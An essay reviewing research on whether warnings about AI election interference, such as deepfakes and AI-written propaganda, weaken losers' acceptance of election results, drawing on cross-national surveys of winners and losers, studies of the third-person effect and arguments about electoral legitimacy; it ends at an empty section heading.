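# Public alarm about AI election interference and the acceptance of election results

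## Losers' consent and the alarm about AI in elections

Since before the 2024 US presidential election, officials, journalists and researchers have warned that people will use artificial intelligence (AI) to deceive voters through faked recordings of candidates, propaganda written by chatbots and automated accounts that pass for citizens. A voter whose candidate has just lost may have heard for months that AI is manipulating the public, yet never knowingly have seen an example. Do the warnings make the defeat harder for her to accept? If so, do they cause more or less damage than the deception itself?

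Political scientists use the term losers' consent for what is at risk, the willingness of those who voted for the losing side to accept the result and the winner's right to govern. The term goes back to Nadeau and Blais's *Accepting the Election Outcome* (1993). They argue that winners will generally be content with a system that has just given them what they wanted, while losers have to accept a procedure as legitimate even though they dislike its outcome, and that an electoral democracy lasts only if a good many losers do so. Where several parties compete, losers are often the majority.

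The Canadian election of 1988 gave Nadeau and Blais an unusually clear case for studying losers' consent. The Conservative government had signed a free trade agreement with the United States, the Liberal majority in the Senate held up the legislation until voters could decide, and the prime minister called an election, which the Conservatives won. Interviewers then asked Canadians whether the result had given the government the right to implement the agreement. Excluding people with no opinion, 93 percent of the winners and 58 percent of the losers said yes. About four in ten losers therefore rejected the government's mandate, in an established democracy and long before deepfakes existed. Among the losers, 42 percent of those who had participated least said yes, compared with 61 percent of those who had participated most. Nadeau and Blais acknowledged that some respondents may have said no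 because they wanted a referendum on free trade or disliked the voting system, not because they objected to elections.

In *Losers' Consent*, Anderson, Blais and colleagues (2005) studied the winner-loser gap across countries, meaning the difference in political attitudes between people who voted for the winning side and people who voted for the losing side. They found that the gap is a persistent feature of democratic politics. They argue that losers' incentives to accept defeat depend partly on who the losers are and partly on the political environment in which they lose. Months of public talk about AI manipulation would seem to be part of that environment.

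### Four attitudes that surveys measure

Researchers rarely observe consent itself. They ask questions, and the questions tap at least four different attitudes, which run from the mildest to the most serious:

1. Dissatisfaction with democracy. Satisfaction with democracy is the answer to a standard survey question on how well democracy works in one's country. Because so many surveys include it, researchers often use it as an indirect measure of consent.
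2. Doubt that the campaign was fair. Someone may believe that money, a biased press or faked videos tilted the contest and still trust every tally.
3. Doubt that officials counted the votes correctly. This and the doubt about the campaign are both parts of perceived electoral integrity, meaning how fair people believe an election was, including the campaign, the voting and the count.
4. Refusal to accept the result, or readiness to protest against it. Only this last attitude is the opposite of losers' consent.

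The order is by seriousness, and people need not go through it step by step. After the Brexit referendum of June 2016, more than 4.1 million people signed a petition for a second vote under new rules, with a 60 percent majority and 75 percent turnout. They were contesting the result, but asking for new rules does not imply that anyone had miscounted.

Much of the research measures satisfaction with democracy and draws conclusions about acceptance of election results. Blais, Bol and Plescia (2026) object in *What Electoral Outcomes Foster Electoral Consent and Dissent?* that people can be dissatisfied with how democracy works without being willing to contest an election, so they asked Germans directly about acceptance and protest. A study of the Brexit vote, *Emotions, Cognitions and Moderation*, supports their objection. It draws on a survey of 1,514 people in the UK about a week after the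 referendum and separates "graceful" losers, who thought the government should accept the result, from "sore" losers, who wanted a second referendum. According to its researchers' post on an LSE blog, satisfaction with democracy was 52 percent among winners and 45 percent among losers overall, but 57 percent among graceful losers and 37 percent among sore losers.

Someone who used satisfaction as a stand-in for consent would go wrong here in both directions. Some 43 in every 100 graceful losers were not satisfied with democracy and accepted the result anyway, while 37 in every 100 sore losers were satisfied and still wanted another vote. The two attitudes are plainly related, since a gap of 20 points is large. But the relation is loose enough that a fall in satisfaction is weak evidence of a fall in acceptance. (The referendum was not legally binding, so a few of the "sore" losers may only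 have been stating a constitutional fact. That would blur the contrast a little.)

An average effect also doesn't show how many people changed their views or by how much. If a warning about AI lowers satisfaction by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, many contented people may have become slightly less contented without coming any closer to rejecting a result, or a small group may have become much less satisfied while most people did not change. The danger to an election differs between these cases even though the average is the same. It is also unclear what people mean by a dissatisfied answer. A person who has just heard about faked videos might be annoyed with technology companies, or with a government that has not outlawed such videos, and still believe firmly in elections.

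The same caution applies, less strongly, to doubts about the campaign or the count. These doubts are closer to refusing the result, but they also depend heavily on who won. DeRagon and Tolbert (2026), in *Partisanship and the Gender Gap in Perceptions of Election Integrity*, describe partisanship and the election outcome as the strongest and most consistent predictors of trust in elections, both in the United States and across countries. Any effect of warnings or fakes would be in addition to these.

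### What AI election interference covers

AI election interference is the use of AI by foreign or domestic actors to deceive voters or disrupt an election. Its best-known form is faked audio, images and video. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, tested popular AI tools between February and August 2026 and again in October. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that every tool produced convincing false content, including a depiction of someone stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and an official-looking federal memo about millions of ineligible voters. Most of the chatbots then failed to recognise the fakes, even their own. The same products did much better in text, where all six chatbots tested this way declined to endorse false claims of election fraud, even under pressure.

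Propaganda written with AI is less visible. In October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were trying to place almost 100 fabricated news stories, under the names of seven invented reporters, with small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets had published the stories. CivAI's *Essential AI Literacy for Elections Professionals in 2026* describes an operation, discovered by the AI company Anthropic, that used the chatbot Claude to write false political content and manage more than 100 accounts that spread it to real users.

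Disinformation is false or misleading information that someone spreads in order to deceive. Chatbot errors fit this definition badly because usually nobody intends them. They are misinformation, the wider term for false information whatever the intent. Before an election in Scotland in May 2026, chatbots answered 34 percent of election questions incorrectly and mixed up candidates, according to Democracy Works' *Democracy's AI-Fueled Information Challenge*. But people can exploit these errors. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) reports on a network of fake local news sites in 14 US states, which researchers believe was built to feed chatbots content that would make their answers favour certain candidates.

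All of this acts on voters, not on ballots. In its October 2026 examples of federal election crimes, the FBI (2026) listed "tampering with ballots" separately from lying about the time, place or manner of voting. Such lies can keep people from voting, and so may change a result, but they do not alter the ballots that were cast. Attacks on voting machinery could, though the public record on them, while limited, is reassuring. Before the 2022 midterms, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA stated that they had no reporting to suggest cyber activity had ever compromised the integrity of any ballots cast, according to CISA's (2022) summary. In June 2026 a report by the security firm Check Point, though otherwise full of warnings, did not find widespread attacks on voting systems or vote counting either, according to MeriTalk's *Hackers Targeting 2026 Midterm Elections, Report Says*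 (2026).

The distinction between persuading voters and tampering with the count matters for losers' consent. A vote cast under a false impression is still a vote, and a count that includes it is still correct, so evidence that AI persuaded people is a reason to complain about the campaign but not to doubt the tally. The phrase "AI interference in the election" covers both persuasion and tampering, and a listener can easily take it to mean tampering, which is more serious.

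### How the alarm grew

According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), the 2024 US presidential election "was supposed to be" the first AI election. Experts had warned that AI could flood voters with deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud, and US intelligence officials had declassified reports on foreign operations that were already experimenting with the technology. The FBI and CISA issued a series of public notices. In one, CISA (2024) said foreign actors were spreading disinformation to cast doubt on the integrity of the democratic process. In a companion notice, it told voters that false claims of hacked voter data were probably meant to sow distrust. These notices are an odd case because officials were warning the public about attempts to make it distrustful.

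*Don't Panic Yet* concludes that the outsized effects predicted for 2024 did not happen and that traditional sources of influence overshadowed AI. The predictions then shifted to the next election. *AI and Elections*, a preview of 2026 by the R Street Institute, a think tank, acknowledges that AI's impact in 2024 was far smaller than people had feared, but says the tools had improved so quickly that the harm could occur in 2026.

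Warnings before the midterms of 3 November 2026 came from many sources. On 1 June Check Point predicted "elevated" cyber threats to campaigns, fundraising platforms and media. It based this partly on the roughly 4,010 web addresses containing the word "vote" that people had registered between 13 April and 14 May. Landers (2026), in *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats*, reported the firm's caveat that a registration does not by itself establish malicious activity. Landers also quoted Kathy Boockvar, Pennsylvania's former chief election official, who found the report consistent with what federal agencies had been telling officials but worried that it might fuel fear among voters.

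In July two members of Congress, Michael Lawler and Josh Gottheimer, wrote to four federal bodies about the risks that AI posed to the midterms. Their letter (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) cited research after the 2024 election in which evaluators rated more than a third of AI answers to voters' questions as harmful or incomplete. That month another member, Deborah Ross, pointed to Russia's use of AI in Moldova and Armenia. Ross (2026) conceded that both attempts had apparently failed but urged the authorities to learn from them.

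By August, the worry also covered the people who would have to answer false claims. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that election security had improved vastly over two decades, but that the federal government had withdrawn much of its support for election officials and the president was repeating falsehoods about elections. In October, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a similar weakening of cooperation.

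The alarm was greatest in October. On the 9th, Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) excerpted a magazine article whose writer called the results of tests of chatbot safeguards "ominous". According to EconoTimes' *FBI, CISA Warn of AI Cyber Threats Ahead of US Midterms* (2026), the FBI warned of scams on the 15th, and the FBI and CISA warned on the 16th that criminals could use AI to write more convincing phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords. A week later, DiMolfetta's *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (2026) reported a warning from Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, two senior Democrats on intelligence matters, about Russian disinformation and more targeted Chinese efforts.

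The scam notice shows how a warning can become more alarming as others repeat it. In *Scammers Exploit 2026 U.S. Midterm Election to Perpetrate Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2026), the FBI wrote that scammers "could exploit" the election for financial fraud and that they use AI to impersonate candidates and campaigns. The danger it described was to people's money and personal data. Four days later, Collins (2026) reported the story under the headline *FBI warns of torrent of scams and deepfakes*, although the bureau had written nothing about a torrent. A reader who saw only the headline would have seen an alarmist warning, one that stresses the danger without saying how far it reaches or how much it persuades. A balanced warning reports the danger together with the evidence on its limits, as Landers did with the web addresses.

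### Warnings against the thing they warn about

This evidence shows that voters had many chances to hear the warnings, but not that the warnings changed any voter's mind about a result. To judge the warnings, researchers need to compare their effect on losers' consent with the effect of AI-made deception, and they need to measure both effects on the same attitude. If they find that a warning lowers satisfaction with democracy and that a fake video raises doubt about the count, they can't tell from those two findings which does more harm.

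The total effect of a fake or a warning depends on how many people it reaches as well as how strongly it affects each of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people see a faked video and 2 percent of them reject a result because of it, or 20,000 people. If warnings have the same effect on only 0.1 percent of the people they reach, but reach 100 million, they lead 100,000 people to reject the result. The fake would cause more rejections than the warnings if it spread widely enough or if the warnings had no effect. The comparison also leaves out people who disbelieve the fake because they heard a warning first, and they should count in the warnings' favor. Three effects therefore need to be measured: how much a warning shifts acceptance of a result, how much the false content shifts it, and how much hearing the warning first reduces the damage from the content.

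## Why a warning could weaken acceptance of a result

Someone who warns voters about deepfakes does not usually claim that officials will miscount the ballots, so it isn't obvious why the warning should make a losing voter less willing to accept the count. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024), in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, offer an explanation. They imagine a loser who is convinced that falsehoods led other voters to act against their own interests, and who asks why she should accept defeat on those terms. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

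1. Voters hear that manipulation is widespread, and believe it.
2. They assume that it fools other people but not themselves.
3. They infer that the result does not express what voters want.
4. They feel less bound by the result.

Researchers can use surveys and experiments to find out whether voters believe the warnings, whether they think other people are gullible, and whether they draw the inference about the result. But that inference, like the feeling of being less bound, also relies on a claim about legitimacy, roughly that a result has authority over the losers only if the voters knew what they were choosing. Researchers might find that every loser reasons this way without learning whether the reasoning is sound.

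The argument can fail at any step. A voter might think that fakes are everywhere but hardly anybody falls for them, or that they fool both parties' voters about equally. She might even think lies decided the election but accept the result because she would rather have a bad government than a fight over who governs.

### Presumed influence

The argument relies on what communication researchers call presumed influence, the belief that a message sways other people. This belief can change a person's own attitudes even if the message swayed nobody. The idea grew out of the third-person effect, which W. Phillips Davison described in *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (1983). He proposed that most people who encounter a persuasive message in the mass media expect it to affect others more than themselves, and that a message sometimes leads to action only because somebody expects it to influence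 others.

In *The Third Person Effect*, Monck recounts one of Davison's examples. In two surveys in 1945, nearly four in five respondents said that the mass killing of Jews in Europe had not changed their attitudes towards Jews in the United States. When interviewers in one of the surveys asked about other people, more than half of the respondents expected attitudes to change, for better or worse. This gap could arise because people overrate the effect of news on others or, as Davison suggested, because they underrate its effect on themselves. The difference matters here because a loser who underrates her own susceptibility but judges other people's correctly is not mistaken about the election.

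*Disconcerted Public* (Bernhard, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) found the same asymmetry in a survey of 5,055 people in Germany in October 2023. About 70 percent saw a high risk that disinformation would influence other people's opinions, while 16 percent saw a high risk to their own. Majorities on the left (77 percent), on the right (72 percent) and in the centre (68 percent) thought others were at high risk. Among respondents who said they had often encountered disinformation in recent months, 82 percent thought others were at high risk, but only 23 percent worried about themselves.

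Bernhard and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether respondents overrate their own abilities or have heard a lot about the supposed influence of disinformation. The two answers also don't strictly conflict. If every German had a one-in-a-hundred chance of being influenced, each would be right to call their personal risk low, but disinformation would still influence hundreds of thousands of other people. So the 54-point gap probably overstates how much respondents overrate themselves.

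Altay and Acerbi (2023), in *People Believe Misinformation Is a Threat Because They Assume Others Are Gullible*, used a cleaner comparison. They asked about 300 people in the UK and 300 in the US how well they themselves, their friends and family, and people in general could identify false news. About 77 percent thought people in general were more vulnerable than they were. Some of them are surely right, as Altay and Acerbi note, but 77 percent of people can't all be better than the typical person at identifying false news.

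They then tested five possible sources of worry about misinformation, including dislike of new technology and the belief that the world is dangerous. The belief that others are more vulnerable than oneself predicted worry best in both countries, with a correlation of about 0.3. Doubts about strangers accounted for most of this link, while confidence in friends and family had no significant relation to worry. The argument depends on distrust of strangers, because they make up almost all of an electorate. The association is modest, though, and surveys taken at one moment can't show whether the distrust causes the worry or the reverse. In a second pair of surveys, more worried people were also more willing to like and share alarmist headlines, so the people whom warnings alarm most may also be the most likely to pass them on.

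Nisbet, Mortenson and Li (2021), in *The presumed influence of election misinformation on others reduces our own satisfaction*, use the theory of procedural justice to explain how believing that others were misled could weaken a result's authority. According to this theory, people accept decisions that go against them as long as they consider the procedure fair and feel that they had a voice in it. A loser who believes that false stories swayed other voters will think the procedure unfair, whether or not the stories swayed anyone. Americans also had more opportunities to form that belief, since the number of television news stories mentioning misinformation rose from 1,875 in 2015 to 6,071 in 2019. But the survey by Nisbet and colleagues measured satisfaction with democracy, and their further claim that the same belief makes the public see winners as less legitimate is theoretical.

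Felix Simon and Sacha Altay apply the argument to AI in *Don't Panic Yet*. They suggest that voters may doubt a result merely because they believe AI could have corrupted the election, especially if the race was close. They also caution against becoming alarmed about this effect, which they expect to be small compared with that of the structural causes that have lowered trust in institutions for decades.

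Losers have a motive to conclude that the result is illegitimate, and they may find it easy to do so. Winners hear the same warnings and may think strangers just as easily misled, but they lack that motive. Altay and Acerbi cite evidence that people consider members of other groups especially vulnerable to misinformation, and suggest that this helps explain why the claim that fake news elected Donald Trump in 2016 was so popular among Democrats. If the argument is right, warnings should widen the winner-loser gap in trust, not just lower everyone's trust by the same amount.

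### Scepticism and excuses

A warning that any recording may be fake could also weaken acceptance among people who have no opinion about how gullible other voters are, by leading them to distrust genuine recordings too. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch list several earlier studies in which warnings made people less inclined to believe information, true or false. Altay and Acerbi add that people in Western democracies mostly get their news from credible sources, so extra scepticism falls mainly on accurate reporting.

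Suppose that 95 of every 100 reports a voter sees are true, and that a warning makes her 10 percentage points less likely to believe any report. For every 100 reports, she will on average reject 9.5 more true ones and 0.5 more false ones. Rejecting the false reports might still matter more if, for example, they claim that ballots were shredded.

General scepticism can affect acceptance of election results because few voters can watch the count. Most learn who won from broadcasters, officials and perhaps a court ruling, and a voter on the losing side who has learned to suspect every video may also suspect footage of officials counting ballots. This is doubt about the tally itself, whereas presumed influence leads first to doubt about the campaign. The size of the danger probably depends on what the warning is about. Simon and Altay cite a finding that alarmist coverage of misinformation, which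 mostly presents it as a social media problem, lowers trust in news on social media but raises trust in print news. People who become sceptical in this way might end up relying on better sources.

Warnings may also give losing politicians an excuse. A candidate who has lost would rather blame manipulation than an unpopular programme, and months of official warnings make that explanation plausible. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch fear that people on either side will use the alarm to dismiss opposing opinions as the product of manipulation. MediaWell's *On Digital Disinformation and Democratic Myths* (2019) suggests that it was more comforting to believe that Donald Trump had hired the right propagandists than to accept that voters chose him. The essay also warns that politicians who come to think the public is easily duped lose a reason to keep their promises. By the same reasoning, they might also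 lose a reason to concede defeat.

Bernhard and colleagues describe a German case. Around the 2021 federal election, the far-right party AfD tried to raise doubts about the legality of the vote. It pointed to accusations of manipulation in the 2020 US election and argued that the same could happen in Germany, particularly with postal ballots. The case shows that a party can build a pretext out of talk of manipulation elsewhere. It doesn't show that official warnings are necessary, since the AfD borrowed its story from American accusations of fraud. (The liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake once the public knows that fakes exist, is a close relative.)

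If the main danger is that warnings give defeated leaders a pretext for rejecting the result, a typical experiment will miss it. Researchers show people an article about disinformation and then question them. This can detect a change in the readers' own beliefs, but not the effect of a defeated leader repeating the warning to millions of supporters who had ignored it the first time.

### How warnings could protect trust

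Warnings could, just as plausibly, make losers more willing to accept results. They could do this through forewarning, which tells people that someone may try to mislead them, or prebunking, which gives people accurate information about a false claim, or about how officials protect elections, before they meet the claim. A losing voter who sees a video of officials destroying ballots has a good reason to reject the count if nobody has prepared her. If she has heard, as CISA told Americans in 2024, that foreign actors spread disinformation to cast doubt on elections, she may look for confirmation first. A false claim of fraud makes people doubt the count itself, while a warning about persuasion mostly makes the campaign look dirty, so preventing a few people from believing in fraud might be worth a slight loss of satisfaction among many. For this to work, the warning has to lower belief in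 false claims much more than belief in true ones, and the worry about general scepticism is that it won't.

Procedural justice can also be an argument for warnings. People who judge an election by its procedure will want to know that somebody is guarding it, and an announcement that investigators have caught a foreign operation is evidence of that. It is also evidence that the operation existed, so a hearer could conclude either that the election is under attack or that its defences work. Details of what officials did about the threat make the second conclusion easier to reach.

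Silence also carries a risk. If officials discover an operation and keep quiet, and the story leaks a month after the vote, the loser has two grievances, the operation and the concealment. She may reasonably wonder what else officials concealed. She also learns of the operation when she already has a reason to want the result overturned. Had officials told her before the vote, she would have judged the news without knowing which side it would help.

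Even sceptics about the AI threat accept part of the case for warning about it. Simon and Altay think the alarm before 2024 may have contributed to the mild outcome, and that overreacting to AI may do less harm on average than underreacting. *Don't Downplay Risks of AI for Democracy*, a mid-2024 article in Just Security, cautions against the false sense of security that followed when early fakes seemed to have changed little. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch limit their argument to Western democracies and expect disinformation to carry greater risk in Taiwan and Ukraine.

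Altay and Acerbi think that alarm does less good once the public knows about the problem. The German public largely knows already. In a survey by Bernhard and colleagues, 84 percent of respondents called online disinformation a big or very big problem for society. Another general warning will teach these people little. A warning about a particular fake or operation could still teach them something, and the arguments about fraud claims and concealment both concern warnings of this kind.

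### When doubt is a reasonable response

Suppose, though, that lies really did mislead many voters. Is the loser who doubts the result then making a mistake?

The best case for her doubt compares voting with consent. A 2020 essay from the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, uses the example of someone deciding whether to explore a cave. A foolish choice made with all the facts is still the person's own, but someone who doesn't understand the nature of the choice has not consented in the same way. Democracies claim authority for their procedures, not for the wisdom of the outcome, so it matters whether voters understood what they were choosing. Allard-Tremblay's *Political Corruption as Deformities of Truth* describes democracy as a procedure of social inquiry into what ought to be done. If that is right, filling the inquiry with lies damages what gives results their authority, however carefully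 officials count the votes.

Hill, Blazejak and Chitrarasu (2026) state in *Misinformation, Disinformation and Electoral Distortion* that an outcome is authentic, and therefore legitimate, only if voters' choices rest on robust and accurate information. They apply this strict form of the principle to Australia's 2023 referendum on an Indigenous Voice to Parliament, in which misleading claims appeared in sources ranging from politicians' speeches to TikTok.

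The principle seems too strong. According to the MediaWell essay, historians and political scientists have found no past era in which the American public was well informed. If legitimacy required accurate information, no American election would have been binding, including those won by the doubtful loser's own side. The principle also has an odd consequence in the Australian case. One of the falsehoods that Hill and colleagues describe was that the electoral authorities were interfering with the result. Under the principle, people who spread this claim would have helped make the result illegitimate by misinforming voters.

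The comparison with consent also has a weakness. When one party to a contract has lied, the law generally lets the deceived party cancel it, not a disappointed third party. In an election, the people said to have been deceived are the winner's voters, who may well stand by their votes. Someone on the losing side can fairly reply that she is not a third party, since she must live under the government they chose. But that gives her a complaint about the campaign, and not obviously a right to disregard the outcome. If it did, each side could void any election it lost by claiming that the other side's voters were duped, and losers' consent exists to settle elections between people who believe this of each other.

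She would also need to show that the lies made a difference. Each voter whom a lie moves from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so lies could produce a four-point win only by moving a net 2 percent or more of all voters to the winner. *Navigating the Limits* (Parenteau, 2025) separates partisan disinformation, which aims to change preferences, from procedural disinformation, which aims to stop people from voting. The calculation is easier to defend for the procedural kind. If a fake notice with the wrong date kept 5,000 people at home in a race decided by 1,000 votes, doubting the result is not paranoid, because the final tally lacks votes that should be in it.

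Michele Giavazzi of the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich takes a position between these, arguing that misinformation and ignorance undermine democratic legitimacy, but only to an extent. That seems the most defensible view, and it makes consent harder to measure. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked people whether it is important to accept election results even if the winning side repeatedly used arguments based on proven falsehoods. Someone who answers no may be a bad loser, or may hold the principle that Hill and colleagues defend.

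Even on their strict principle, however, a result is undermined only if voters were actually deceived. A voter who has heard only that fakes exist doesn't know how many people saw them, how many believed them or which side they helped. If she rejects the result on that basis, she has made a mistake, whichever theory of legitimacy is correct.

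## Cross-national surveys of election winners and losers

Losing voters are less satisfied with democracy than winning voters, whether or not anyone has warned them about AI. Any harm from such warnings would add to this gap, so judging how large that harm is requires knowing how wide the gap already is and what widens it. Researchers have measured the gap in dozens of countries, mostly by asking about satisfaction with democracy and only recently about acceptance of a result.

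### A gap that has almost doubled

*The development of the winner-loser gap* (Dawson, 2026) pooled 1.24 million survey responses collected in 92 democracies between 1995 and 2024 by seven projects, including the European Social Survey, Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro. Dawson counted people as winners if they had voted for a party that entered the government, or for the president's side in a presidential system, and other voters as losers. Some projects offered four answers to the satisfaction question and others a longer scale, so Dawson converted every answer to a number between 0 and 1.

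For each year, Dawson estimated how much more satisfied winners were than losers in the same country, adjusting for age, gender and education. Dawson then fitted a straight line through the yearly estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The line rises from 5.5 percentage points to 10.3. Single years are a poor guide, since the estimate was 1.3 points for 2001 and 10.9 for 2003. But the trend is between 0.14 and 0.17 points a year whether or not Dawson weights countries by population, so it probably doesn't depend on which countries the projects covered.

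The gap between winners and losers grew mostly because losers' satisfaction fell over the three decades while winners' stayed roughly level. Losers increasingly resemble people who did not vote.

The pattern varies between countries. In the United Kingdom, winners are about as satisfied as they used to be, but losers are much less satisfied. In Poland the gap grew by a similar amount, but there winners became more satisfied. In the United States the gap has shrunk slightly because both groups have become less satisfied, winners a little faster than losers. Dawson advises caution about single countries because their data are noisy. Still, the American trend covers the years in which a crowd stormed the Capitol over an election result, so a country can evidently have a crisis over accepting election results without a growing gap in satisfaction.

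Dawson tested two explanations for the growth. One is that democratic institutions have weakened in many countries, leaving losers less protected against the government they voted against. The other is that politics has become more polarised. Dawson estimates that institutional decline accounts for 27 percent of the growth (uncertainty range 15 to 47 percent) and polarisation for 17 percent (below zero to 57 percent). Dawson interprets the second estimate as little evidence that polarisation matters, but it is too imprecise to rule out a large effect.

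Most of the growth in the gap between winners and losers therefore has no established cause. Warnings about disinformation might have contributed in the last decade, but something else must have widened the gap in the two decades before. The gap has grown steadily since the mid-1990s, while American television's coverage of misinformation, for instance, only took off after 2015.

Dawson concludes that the trend makes losers more likely to reject results, but the data measure satisfaction, not acceptance. The surveys also interviewed different people each time, and where power changes hands regularly, people who lost in 2004 may have won in 2008.

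### Satisfaction and support for democratic norms

Tomic, Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Winners' Restraint or Affective Majoritarianism?*, used surveys that followed 35 elections in 30 countries between 2016 and 2021 to test whether unhappy losers were turning against democracy itself, in which case they should also be less attached to its rules. On a five-point scale, winners were 0.33 points more satisfied with democracy than losers. The gap was 0.19 points after accounting for party size, which matters because voters of large parties tend to be more satisfied anyway and large parties enter government more often.

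Respondents also said how far they agreed with two statements about norms: that a strong leader is good even if the leader bends the rules to get things done, and that the majority should always get its way, even if minorities lose rights as a result. Winners agreed with each statement 0.06 points more than losers did, about a third of the gap in satisfaction.

The gap in satisfaction between winners and losers grew with affective polarisation, meaning how much warmer people feel towards their own party than towards its rivals. There was no real gap among the least polarised voters, but it reached about half a point among the most polarised, mainly because polarised losers were so dissatisfied. Polarisation did not widen the gap on the two norms.

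People who vote for losing parties may have been dissatisfied before they lost, so Tomic and colleagues also looked for elections whose outcome became clear while a survey was under way. After New Zealand's 2017 election, most observers expected the National Party, which had come first, to govern with a smaller party, New Zealand First. On 19 October New Zealand First chose Labour instead. Interviewers questioned 1,019 people before the announcement and 789 afterwards. Before it, Labour and National voters were almost equally satisfied with democracy, at 3.56 and 3.54 out of 5. Afterwards National voters were 0.3 points less satisfied, while Labour voters' satisfaction had not changed. National voters' views on the two norms did not change either. The only change on the norms was that Labour voters, now on the winning side, became somewhat more favourable to leaders who bend the rules.

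In Chile, interviews took place before and after Gabriel Boric narrowly defeated José Antonio Kast in the presidential run-off of December 2021. The questionnaire asked about trust in government instead of satisfaction with democracy. Trust rose by 0.63 points on a scale from 0 to 10 among Boric's voters and did not change among Kast's, and neither group's views on norms changed. In New Zealand the losers' attitudes had changed instead, so a gap between winners and losers does not always come from losers' resentment.

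Tomic and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the stable norms. Citizens may support limits on power out of principle, or because they expect to be in opposition again one day. The second kind of support lasts only while people trust elections and think their side could win the next one. A warning that persuaded losers that no future contest would be fair could damage this support, even if their principles did not change.

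These results are reassuring about support for democratic norms, but they don't measure losers' consent. Nobody asked respondents whether they accepted the result of the election they had just lost. A loser who believes that officials stole the election, or that lies swung the vote, can fully support norms such as majority rule and still reject the winner, because she thinks the result violated them.

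### Asking about acceptance itself

Blais and colleagues came closer to measuring consent in a March 2024 survey that asked 5,370 German adults whether they would accept each of five invented federal election outcomes. Each outcome listed the parties' shares of seats in parliament, the governing parties and their shares of cabinet posts, and the chancellor's party. A computer drew the seat shares at random, within ten points of the parties' standing in the polls, and then formed a majority coalition.

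Respondents rated each outcome from 0 (not acceptable at all) to 10 (completely acceptable). If they gave less than 5, they also rated how likely they would be to join a protest contesting it. They rated 55 percent of the outcomes below 5 and 29 percent at 0. For 23 percent of the outcomes, they rated their likelihood of protesting above the midpoint.

Ratings depended mostly on the party that people liked least. When its share of the cabinet went from nothing to half, acceptance fell by 2.2 points and the likelihood of protest rose by 2.1. The same increase for a respondent's favourite party raised acceptance by only 0.7 points. The chancellorship was a partial exception, because having one's own party in that office raised acceptance by 1.4 points, while having the most disliked party there lowered it by about 1 point. The number of parties in the coalition, its familiarity and whether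 it included the largest party made little or no difference.

These results do not show that most Germans reject most elections. The computer could combine any parties that had enough seats between them, including some that would never govern together. "Acceptable" can also mean "tolerable" in ordinary speech, and someone who gives a coalition 2 out of 10 may still intend to obey its laws and vote against it in four years. Because the descriptions included a government, people may have been rejecting the coalition rather than the vote. The answers about protest are harder to explain in these ways, although Blais and colleagues point out that some respondents may have wanted to protest against a government they considered dangerous to democracy.

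Even so, the study gives the best available baseline for judging the effect of warnings. Its descriptions of invented elections didn't mention fraud, foreign interference or faked videos, yet respondents leaned towards protesting nearly a quarter of the outcomes. If many people reject a result after seeing a warning, researchers cannot attribute that to the warning without knowing how many would have rejected the result anyway.

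### Which losers, which elections and when

*Losers' Dissent* (Schäfer and Wenker, 2025) found that, in surveys from 39 countries, losing an election lowered satisfaction with democracy nearly three times as much among the most populist voters as among the least populist. The paper defines populists as people who see politics as a fight between a united, virtuous people and a corrupt elite. A fair defeat is hard to imagine for someone who thinks the people all want the same thing.

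That comparison can't rule out that dissatisfied people become populists and then vote for parties that lose. Schäfer and Wenker therefore used a panel of Germans who had answered the same question before and after the elections of 2017 and 2021. Losing lowered satisfaction by about 12 percentage points among the most populist, but winning or losing made no difference among the least populist. A Dutch panel covering three elections showed a similar pattern. However, the German finding is no longer statistically significant when Schäfer and Wenker leave out voters of the far-right AfD.

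In the study by Blais and colleagues, AfD supporters were on average the most accepting of the invented outcomes, perhaps because the computer sometimes put their party in power, which no real federal election has done. But even when the Greens, the party most of them disliked most, were in government, they gave the outcome an average of 4.4. Green supporters gave 2.5 when the AfD was in government. Populists who lose may judge democracy more harshly than other losers do without being the readiest to reject a particular result, or the invented results may have felt too remote to upset them. The two studies used different questions, so they can't show which explanation is right.

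In Austria's 2024 election, the populist FPÖ won the most seats but the other parties kept it out of government, which gave its voters reason to feel robbed. Donovan and Bowler's *Causes and Consequences of Confidence in Democratic Elections* (2026) describes a study of that election, which found that the usual boost from supporting the winning party may reverse in such a case.

#### The quality of the election

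Much of the evidence suggests that people find it easier to lose a clean election than a dirty one. Schäfer and Wenker conclude from a review of earlier research that the satisfaction gap between winners and losers is smaller where democracy works better and elections have more integrity, and that losers who think the procedure was unfair are more dissatisfied. Tomic and colleagues also found a larger satisfaction gap in lower-quality democracies, but no larger gap in support for norms.

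*Sore losers on election night?* (Bäckström 2025) cites research in which actual fraud did not widen the gap between winners and losers and may have narrowed it. That could happen if winners of a fraudulent election are ashamed of it, or at least less pleased. Donovan and Bowler compared 38 democracies and found that people have more confidence in elections that experts rate highly, with a moderate correlation of 0.47. The relationship fades when the analysis includes all the countries in the same worldwide survey. In the United States, one study Donovan and Bowler review found that losers lost less confidence in well-run counties, whereas DeRagon and Tolbert found no link between how well a state runs its elections and how much its residents trust them.

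One difficulty is that "confidence in elections" covers both the campaign and the count. In surveys from 2017 to 2022 reported by Donovan and Bowler, 78 percent of Americans said that officials usually count votes fairly, while 65 percent said that rich people often buy elections. In Germany the shares were 95 and 15 percent. An American whose confidence is already low because of the influence of money might also start to worry about AI, and her answer to a single question about confidence would stay the same.

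#### Time since the vote

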